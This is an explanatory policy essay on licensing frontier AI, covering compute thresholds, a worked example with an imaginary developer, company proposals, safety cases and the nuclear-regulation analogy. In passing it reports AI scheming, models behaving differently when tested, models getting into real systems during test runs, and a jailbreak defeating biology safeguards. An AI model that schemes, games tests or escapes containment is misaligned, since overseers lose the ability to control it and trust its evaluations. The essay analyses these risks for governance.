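ControlAI's threshold for computing facilities is surprisingly low. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip that came out in 2022, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so about 100 of them would reach 10^17. Biden's reporting rule for computing clusters started at a level a thousand times higher. Even running at full speed, a facility on ControlAI's threshold would take

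10^25 / 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or just over three years,

to train a model big enough to need a training licence. A low threshold makes it harder for a developer to split a large training run among many small data centres. It would also cover universities and ordinary businesses that could never train a frontier model by themselves.

### Which stages would it cover?

In Smith's example of his three licences, Microsoft would need one for the data centre, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers. He also mentions simpler arrangements, in which a government could issue a single licence before development begins, or require one only for release but refuse it if the developer had trained the model carelessly.

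That last arrangement gives a developer a reason to be careful during training, but it can't undo a theft of the weights. Anderljung and colleagues see theft and internal use as reasons to license development as well. They point out that American law already controls some risky research. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone tests them, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and pass a security check.

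ControlAI proposes a training licence and an application licence, but no separate licence for releasing a model. The training licence is supposed to keep the model safe "before, during, and after development", and the application licence would cover other companies' products that use the model. A company that used a licensed model to run a homework helper would get automatic approval, but one that significantly increased the model's abilities, perhaps by giving it new tools, would have to wait for a decision.

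### What would the company have to prove, and to whom?

Before training, there is no model to test, so a regulator has to rely on evidence about the company. Anderljung and colleagues suggest the company should have enough security to prevent theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks of the planned run. ControlAI would require a plan for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting the system down if the risks became unacceptable.

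Before release, the developer could show what the model does in tests. Anderljung and colleagues want the tests to cover which dangerous abilities the model has and how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. Outside experts would need enough time and access to check the results. Anderljung and colleagues also argue for judging a model by how much risk it adds. If anyone can already find instructions for a weapon in a library, a chatbot that repeats them has not made the weapon much easier to build.

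ControlAI sets a harder test for what it calls "unbounded" AI. Nobody could develop or deploy a system without a robust safety case about its dangerous abilities. It would also ban some things outright, including AI that improves other AI systems and AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. (ControlAI's later Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill kept the idea of a ban but dropped the licences.)

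Whoever decides on licences will need staff who understand the evidence. Smith considers the US Commerce Department, which already tests models and runs export controls, and the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and knowledge of nuclear secrets. A new agency could concentrate on AI but would have to recruit from scratch. In Britain, ControlAI would give the job to AISI because it already has the expertise. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee preferred a separate regulator, which would keep AISI's scientists out of enforcement. That might help AISI stay on good terms with developers who now cooperate voluntarily.

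None of the four proposals sets a deadline for a decision, although Smith thinks speed may be the regulator's most important attribute. They also don't specify how much a developer could change a model before needing a new licence. Companies adjust their chatbots constantly, so requiring a new application for every adjustment would be unworkable. But a large update could add a dangerous ability to a model that had passed its tests.

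All four would let the authority act after granting a licence. Anderljung and colleagues compare this with financial regulation, where supervisors can withdraw a bank's authorisation. ControlAI's version for other countries, also called *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would let the regulator delete a developer's systems and pursue the developer under criminal law if it broke the prohibitions.

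### Larkmoor applies

Suppose that Britain adopts Smith's three licences and gives an imaginary Frontier AI Authority 60 days for each decision. Larkmoor has already obtained the licence for its data centre by showing that thieves, hackers and dishonest employees would struggle to steal anything from it.

On 1 March Larkmoor applies to train a model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. It submits a risk assessment, a forecast of the model's abilities based on smaller models, and a list of test results that would make it stop. The Authority grants the licence on 30 April, on condition that Larkmoor tests a copy of the model halfway through training. With 50,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, training takes

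1.1 × 10^26 / (50,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 64 days.

Larkmoor starts on 1 May and finishes on 4 July. It spends the rest of the month on tests with outside experts, then applies for a deployment licence on 1 August. The experts find that the model can help scientists design vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict which changes to a virus would let it evade those vaccines.

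Anderljung and colleagues give a nearly identical example of a model that has severe risks but also safe uses. They would allow its release with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers, limits on further training by users, and close monitoring. If the safeguards couldn't reduce the risk enough, they would keep the model off the market and have the developer consider deleting it. On 30 September the Authority lets Larkmoor offer the model as a hosted service, but refuses permission to publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards.

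The two reviews took 120 of the 213 days between Larkmoor's first application and its release. The company could have saved 60 of those days by applying to train while it was still building the data centre.

From 4 July until the end of September, Larkmoor's engineers can use the model unless the development licence forbids it. None of the three licences in Smith's scheme is specifically for internal use, so the Authority would have to control such use through licence conditions. ControlAI's scheme would prohibit the engineers from using the model to develop its successor, even after the release.

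In December a customer finds a jailbreak that defeats the biology safeguards. The Authority suspends that part of the service until Larkmoor fixes the problem, and would revoke the licence only if the company had hidden it or ignored an order. Revocation would stop Larkmoor from selling the model, but the weights would still be on its servers, so the Authority would need a further power to make the company secure or delete them.

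### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025, but in June 2026 Amodei wrote that "now the risks are clearly here" and called for binding regulation. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted a system based on America's aviation regulator, in which AI models would have to pass technical inspections before release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked for governments to have the legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

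Anthropic's detailed plan, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), did not quite amount to a licence. Its rules would cover developers that have models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. An independent evaluator would then publish its own view.

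One option in the framework would let an agency act if the company had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the company, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. A company that met the reporting and assessment requirements could release a model without waiting for approval.

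In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of progress at the frontier. He still opposed a pause, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

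The June framework had concentrated on blocking deployment. Amodei now wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well, according to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026). His proposed speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and an authority could extend the wait substantially. This comes close to a licence for one kind of internal use, except that the company could go ahead after the wait if the authority did nothing.

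To control the pace of progress, Amodei suggested either limiting companies' computing power for AI research or capping models' abilities at certain levels until safety improves to match. He preferred the second approach because it rewards companies for making models safer instead of just slowing companies down. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic will itself try a waiting period of only 14 days.

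OpenAI's position has changed more than once. Altman proposed a licensing agency to a Senate committee in 2023. In May 2025, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead, The Washington Post reported. In June 2026, the company objected to government officials choosing who could use GPT-5.6, at least as a long-term arrangement. But in September, according to Reuters, it called for mandatory national safety rules.

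On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human capabilities. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold in a series. This resembles a licence condition, but the essay names no law or authority to enforce it. OpenAI wants shared standards because it makes costly safety decisions, such as its pause in September, without knowing whether its rivals are doing the same.

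The company would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models score lower. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, but companies would have to use the same text and allow for the different ways their models divide it into tokens. Perplexity also doesn't measure danger directly. Extra training in hacking could make a model much more dangerous without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so OpenAI is right to suggest using other tests too.

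Some politicians think all of this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a ban on superintelligence: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

### Would licensing protect the biggest companies?

When Amodei published his June proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. They have some reason to be suspicious. If an application costs $20 million to prepare, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 4% for one that takes in $500 million. A large company can also afford to wait for a decision, while a start-up might run out of money.

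The effect depends on who needs a licence. Anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to apply, and Anthropic's thresholds would exempt a developer with low revenue and a small research budget. But a small company's model might be just as dangerous as a large one's. Anderljung and colleagues instead suggest subsidies for smaller applicants, which would keep their models within the scheme.

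Large companies could also come to dominate the regulator, since they employ most of the people who understand frontier models. An inspector who hopes to work for OpenAI may be too lenient with it. The usual remedies include making officials wait before they can join companies they have regulated, rotating inspectors between jobs, and giving other interest groups a say in the rules. These help, but the regulator also has to pay well enough to keep its experts.

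### Would the thresholds and tests work?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model as capable as Larkmoor's would need less than 10^25 FLOP after

8 × log2(1.1 × 10^26 / 10^25) ≈ 28 months.

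Somebody could then build an equally dangerous model without a licence. The estimate is uncertain, and each halving could plausibly take from five to 14 months, but even at 14 months this would become possible in about four years.

Training compute also misses other sources of ability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1, which OpenAI released in 2024 and had trained to reason before answering. It performed better when it had more computing power for that reasoning. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in California's vetoed bill.

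Even counting the compute is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the compute one model uses to generate training data for another. A regulator could answer these questions and lower the threshold every year, but a lower threshold would also cover more harmless models, which would take up inspectors' time.

The tests have problems too. Smith says the science of AI evaluation is in its infancy, and even leading developers discover new abilities in their models after release. If the Authority relies on a poor test, it may refuse a safe model or approve a dangerous one, and the approval could make everyone less careful.

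A government could start with licence conditions it knows how to check, such as whether a company protects its model weights, which an inspector can verify without a perfect test for deception. For a model that passes its tests but leaves a lot of doubt, Anderljung and colleagues suggest a monitoring period of perhaps a year, with extra restrictions on sharing the weights. They also suggest that developers repeat a short risk assessment every few months, because users find new ways to get more out of a model. Approval need not protect a company from lawsuits. InfoCom notes that under Amodei's proposal, companies that followed the rules would remain liable for the harm they caused.

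### Open weights and foreign developers

A British licence could stop Larkmoor from publishing its weights, but it could not stop a company in Shanghai from publishing weights for a model that was just as capable. If that happened, the licence would have harmed a British company without making the public much safer.

Licensing has more effect on foreign companies that need something from the country. A government can refuse to let them sell a hosted service there, and ControlAI's compute licence would cover the large data centres needed to serve millions of users. But a small group of criminals running a downloaded model might need only a few chips. A single country can at most delay the release of the most dangerous weights at home and try to persuade other countries to do the same. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, arguing that a longer American lead would give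 developers time to be careful.

Anthropic denies wanting to ban open-weight models. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* reports the view of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they can be riskier than closed models, partly because it is hard to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use. A licensing authority that agreed would probably demand stronger evidence of safety before letting a company publish a model's weights. This might effectively ban open-weight releases of the most capable models, even if the law did not explicitly prohibit them.

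### What would be lost by waiting?

In August 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

A review delays each model, but it needn't permanently slow progress. If Larkmoor finishes a new model every 90 days and each one waits 60 days for approval, customers still get a new model every 90 days, but each arrives 60 days later than it could have. That delay does little harm if the model is a better writing assistant, but it is more serious if the model finds flaws in hospital software and criminals will soon have something similar.

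The Authority could let trusted defenders use such a model while it reviewed the wider release. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.6, though it objected to the arrangement. Choosing the first users by published criteria would address part of that objection.

Officials may also be too cautious, because they would be blamed for approving a model that caused a disaster, while few people would hear about a discovery that their caution delayed by six months. Parliament could counter this by treating an application as approved if the Authority missed its deadline. But if the Authority were understaffed, models could then be approved without anyone having examined them.

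### Could a government abuse the power?

One objection to licensing is that a government can refuse licences to companies it dislikes. The US government's restriction of two Anthropic models in June 2026 strengthened this concern. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* called the action "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious". But the government acted without a licensing law, and such a law could have required it to publish criteria, give written reasons and allow an appeal.

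Anthropic suggests several protections. The agency might have to ask a court to impose each penalty, with temporary orders only for emergencies. It might be allowed to act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike. These limits would restrain honest ministers as well as vindictive ones. The agency might have no power to stop a release even if its own scientists found a danger that the independent evaluator had missed.

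Under the US Constitution, courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A developer could argue that requiring a licence to release a model is also prior restraint.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who objected to needing an export licence to publish source code. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. Model weights may get less protection than source code, because people can read code to learn how a program works but can't usefully read billions of numbers. In May 2025, at an early stage of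 a case, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's answers were protected speech.

On this basis, a licence to publish weights should be the hardest kind to defend and a training licence the easiest, since a training licence regulates the operation of a very large machine. A law would also be easier to defend if officials could refuse a model for its ability to help make weapons but not for opinions in its output. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must act quickly, get a prompt decision from a court and carry the burden of proof. Anthropic's idea of making the agency go to court would fit that ruling well.

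### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of the trouble with thresholds by regulating the companies that build frontier AI. A law could cover any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year, perhaps five to ten firms in the United States. The rules could then address all of those firms' risky activities, including how they guard secret algorithms and whether an employee could sabotage their safety systems.

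This decides who has to follow the rules, but the paper leaves open whether anyone needs permission. A government could license the company once, as it licenses a bank, and then inspect it regularly without approving each model. Larkmoor could train and release models freely as long as it remained fit to do so. The weak point is that the rules could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by copying a larger company's. Anthropic's proposal would widen this gap, because it would cover only developers that meet both a compute threshold and a financial one.

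### Audits with a power to stop

Under this approach, a developer goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. The Commons committee, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic in its June framework all propose versions of it. Larkmoor could have released its model on 1 August instead of 30 September. If an auditor had found the problem with the virus predictions in October, the regulator could have suspended the service.

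The public would have had two more months of benefit and two months of risk. That may be worthwhile for a hosted chatbot with moderate abilities, but it makes no sense for published weights, because the regulator can't suspend them.

The system also depends on the auditors, and developers may choose lenient ones. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators for rigour and assign the best ones to companies at random. It would also consider paying evaluators from a common industry fund, so that none depends on the company it examines.

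### Liability and insurance

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and it usually knows more about its model than any official does. This works badly when the harm could be greater than the company is worth. Suppose that a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. If the company has only $50 billion to lose, its own expected loss is

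0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million,

which is a twentieth as much.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award extra damages when a model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. Companies would then pay for the risk they had taken while they still had the money. He would also require them to carry insurance. An insurer could refuse to cover a careless developer, which would make it a kind of private licensing authority. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes.

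### Making society harder to hurt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject licensing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which leaves time to adapt. They treat licences to build powerful AI as a form of nonproliferation, an attempt to keep a technology in few hands. They think this would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile, because a single flaw could affect everyone who depended on the few approved models.

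Some critics of licensing would concentrate on resilience, making attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. Companies can use AI to find weaknesses in their own software before criminals do, and email filters can catch a fraudulent message whoever wrote it. These defences also work against attacks that use foreign and open-weight models, which a licence can't control. Anthropic's framework also recommends disease surveillance and stockpiles, but as an addition to regulation, and the company warns that they take years to build.

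The disagreement is largely about whether dangerous abilities will arrive faster than hospitals and power companies can improve their defences. If they do, a licence could give those organisations more time. The incidents of 2026 give some support to each side, since Hugging Face caught its intruders but the first two organisations that Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing.

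## How far does the comparison with nuclear regulation hold?

People who want governments to license frontier AI often point to nuclear power. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Altman has suggested an AI counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Afina and Lewis (2023) complained in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the parallel was "distorting the conversation about regulation".

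The comparison is difficult partly because nuclear law deals with two dangers. A power station might have an accident, so its operator needs a site licence, consent at each stage and a safety case. Someone might also divert plutonium or enriched uranium to make a bomb, so inspectors count the material and visit the places that hold it. One of these sets of controls could suit AI even if the other does not.

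| Feature of nuclear technology | Does frontier AI share it? | Effect on the case for each tool |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters are rare but extreme | Possibly; no AI disaster on that scale has happened | Supports a licence and staged consent, since waiting to learn from disasters costs too much |
| Bystanders bear the risk | Yes | Supports a safety case that an outsider checks |
| Few operators | Yes at the frontier, no just behind it | Supports a site licence, since inspectors can get to know each company |
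| Scarce, detectable inputs | Yes for training, much less for running a model | Supports a site licence for data centres, and accounting for chips |
| Harm crosses borders | Yes | Supports international inspection |
| Nobody can copy the dangerous material | No | Undermines accounting for weights |
| Each plant has a narrow purpose | No | Undermines a single safety case for every use |
| Engineers can predict how a design will behave | Only roughly | Undermines one decision before training; supports staged consent during it |
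| Physics and failure records give a probability | No | Undermines numerical targets in a safety case |
| The technology began in government | No | Makes inspection harder, because companies hold most of the expertise |

The similarity with the best evidence is harm to bystanders. Neither Hugging Face nor Medicare had agreed to take part in an OpenAI test. Bystanders can't refuse a risky product the way customers can, which is a good reason to make the developer satisfy someone other than its customers. There is less evidence so far for the claim of extreme harm, since the break-ins of 2026 aren't known to have hurt anyone.

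### Counting plutonium, chips and weights

The IAEA's inspectors can audit a store of plutonium much as an accountant audits cash. They work out

missing material = (opening stock + deliveries) − (shipments + closing stock).

If a store held 100 kilograms in January, received 20, shipped 30 and held 82 in December, the missing amount is (100 + 20) − (30 + 82) = 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a first bomb.

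This doesn't work for weights. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. A thief who copies the file leaves the original behind, so an audit would find nothing missing. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises the case made by critics, who are right that intangible things are hard to safeguard in this way.

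Chips are a better candidate. A secret training run of 10^26 FLOP that lasted 100 days would need about

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips,

where 4 × 10^14 is the number of operations a second that each chip sustains and 8.64 × 10^6 is the number of seconds in 100 days. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would draw more than 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company.

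But an inspector who finds the chips doesn't know what they are for. The uranium in fuel for most power reactors is 3% to 5% uranium-235, compared with usually about 90% in a bomb, so a laboratory can tell them apart by testing a sample. The same chip can train a dangerous model or a weather-forecasting model. The compute needed for a given level of AI performance was also estimated to halve every eight months, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall at that rate. A chip inventory would help a regulator find the companies to inspect, but somebody would still have to check what the chips were running.

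### Why a model has no agreed risk target

Suppose a government took ONR's basic level for an accident that kills 100 people or more, 1 in 100,000 a year, and applied it to a chatbot that has a billion conversations a year. Each conversation could carry a risk of no more than

10^-5 / 10^9 = 10^-14.

Testing can't establish a failure rate that low. If testers see no failures in n independent conversations, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show the rate is low enough, they would need 300 trillion conversations without a failure, all representative of real use.

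Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail without testing it for 300,000 years, because they can combine the failure records of pumps, valves and generators. A model can't be divided into parts like this. Its tendency to refuse a request depends on billions of numbers at once, and no accepted theory predicts how often the refusal will fail. Attackers also look for these failures on purpose, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

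The nearest thing to a failure record may be Anthropic's review of its test runs, in which models got into real systems about once in every 23,500 runs. That rate comes from one company's mix of models and tests, with an internet connection left open by mistake, and may not hold for the next model.

Setting a target also requires agreement on what counts as a disaster and how often the public should tolerate one. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out its thinking on tolerable nuclear risk in 1988, after the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station recommended it. AI has had no equivalent exercise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a definition used by AI safety researchers, under which a catastrophe means thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage, and asks who decides whether the same fault is a hazard when it does less harm.

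They suggest that AI developers use the British test of reducing risk as low as is reasonably practicable, which doesn't need an exact probability. The test works for ordinary hazards but gives odd results for human extinction. If the harm is treated as infinite, no precaution is too expensive and nobody could run the model. A regulator would have to put a finite limit on the harm or prohibit certain models.

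### What AI safety cases can show

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies and regulators use safety cases, as industries such as nuclear power and aviation do. AISI has since worked on outlines of safety cases for AI, which can cover training as well as deployment. Two of the main approaches are inability arguments and control arguments. In an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the model can't do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack. In a control argument, the developer assumes that the model might try and shows that the safeguards would stop it.

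An inability argument is easier to check, but it depends on how hard the testers tried, and it stops working once models become capable enough. A control argument can still work for a capable model. Its evidence comes mainly from people and other models attacking the safeguards, so the strength of that evidence depends on how skilled the attackers are.

Feakins and colleagues, from the older field of safety engineering, think most work on AI safety cases starts too late. They complain that AI developers argue a model is safe because the developers found nothing wrong with it at deployment. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. An AI safety case built the same way would begin with an explanation of what the developer put in the training data and why.

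AI has few industry standards to build on. A car maker can aim for a safety level defined in an international standard, while each AI developer defines its own. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but a nuclear regulator would want to know why the remaining scheming is acceptable, and no standard defines an acceptable level.

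A further problem is that a safety case covers a particular use in a particular setting, and a frontier model has millions of both. Aircraft makers deal with this by building on the engine maker's safety evidence. A hospital that puts a frontier model into its own software can't do the same, because developers don't provide safety cases for the model as a component, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

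A safety case can also do harm if people write it to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed the aircraft was safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks that safety cases are bad for AI developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

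### OpenAI's September 2026 proposal

In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that its safeguards worked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It restarted the run on 28 August. The pause was much like a nuclear hold point, except that OpenAI itself decided when to resume.

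A month later the company proposed making such decisions routine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and says that one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult to make, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

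Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The training team documents how it will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
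4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time. If a new weakness undermines the safety case, the company must begin pausing every run that relied on it.

The written dissent is a good defence against the Nimrod problem. Staged consent also suits AI better than a single decision before training, because a developer can save a copy of the model partway through and test it. But OpenAI's procedure has only internal checks, like those that preceded ONR's decision on the reactor vessel at Hinkley Point C, and no outside regulator equivalent to ONR. Everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight.

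The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) filled some of this gap by describing a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. This may be the closest any frontier developer has publicly come to nuclear practice.

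The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praises the September list but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants an attempted breach to count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. That seems right, since even a failed attempt reveals something about the model.

Common standards would make these documents easier to judge. In September OpenAI asked for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

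### An IAEA for AI

Altman told an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world "may need something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an international agency that would monitor companies and their computing clusters, and might send its own inspectors. A milder version would certify each country's regulation and leave national authorities to oversee the companies. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, asks why the safety testing that Britain and the United States arrange for themselves shouldn't be available to the UN's other 191 members.

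Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepts that the IAEA's safeguards give confidence that countries haven't diverted nuclear material, but doubts that they suit AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns against copying the IAEA without its "epistemic foundation", or how it establishes facts. The IAEA weighs and samples material, and an AI agency would need some measurement that every company and country made the same way.

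OpenAI's suggested measure, perplexity, isn't ready for that. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published.

Supporters reply that the IAEA also began with modest powers. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Now 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments founded the IAEA in 1957, during a tense phase of the Cold War, so rivalry between the leading powers doesn't rule out a similar agency.

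The bigger difficulty is that most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which, as recognised nuclear powers, accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily. An AI agency with the same inspection rules would have its weakest powers in the two countries where most of the developers are. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for inspections because the same rules bind every member, including both of those countries. International inspectors watched the United States destroy its chemical weapons stockpile.

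Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence rather than rely on inspection, because it would pursue its own objectives, whereas nuclear weapons are tools that people control. A ban would still need inspectors to check that nobody was breaking it.

None of this is close to happening. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Amodei asked for common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents, but the United States opposed a global regulator (from Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). Incident reporting looks the most achievable. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The United States and the Soviet Union both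 signed the convention, which did not require inspectors.

### Did nuclear licensing buy safety, or cost and delay?

Critics of licensing can point to its high cost. NuScale, an American company, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing to get one small reactor design certified. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC changed its requirements while many plants were under construction, and their owners had to redo finished work. Licensing can also lead to more deaths if it delays or prevents a reactor from opening and a coal plant runs in its place. Our World in Data estimates that coal kills roughly 25 people for every terawatt-hour of electricity and nuclear power about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima.

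Regulation doesn't explain all the cost, however. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that indirect expenses such as supervising workers made up more than half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987. They put the growing cost of containment buildings down only partly to safety rules. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia got their licences in 2012 and didn't both enter service until 2024, and during that time their designer went bankrupt. South Korea licenses reactors too, and its construction costs fell over several decades. (Investigators there later found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for parts, so some of the saving may have come at the expense of safety.)

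The benefits of licensing are harder to show, because nobody knows how many accidents it prevented. The accident at Three Mile Island offers some evidence that it helped. About half of the reactor's core melted, but studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. American regulators had required a containment building, which kept in most of the radioactive material, whereas the Chernobyl reactor had no comparable building.

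The Fukushima plant was licensed, but a commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. So the safety benefit probably comes from an independent regulator that can make a company change its plans, and a licence is one way to give the regulator that power. For AI, the cost evidence is a reason to set the tests before a training run begins and to change them during the run only for a serious new danger.

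### Medicines, aircraft and biological research

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare for its proposals on AI safety documents. Combining approaches from several fields makes sense because the danger from an AI model changes over its life.

**Biological research** is the closest match for training and internal testing. A virus can be grown from a tiny sample, much as model weights can be copied, and an escape of either may be impossible to reverse. Britain sorts work with genetically modified microbes into four classes. Similar rules for AI could let developers run ordinary experiments after notifying a regulator, but require consent for tests like the ones OpenAI was running before the attack on Hugging Face, which measured a model's hacking skills with its refusals reduced. Classifying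 AI work would be harder, because biologists know roughly what an organism does before they classify it, while a developer may discover the right class only after training.

A developer can first release an AI system to a few trusted users, as a drug trial begins with a few volunteers. But trials that are good at finding common harms often miss rare ones. If a side effect doesn't appear in a trial of 3,000 patients, it could still affect 1 in 1,000 people.

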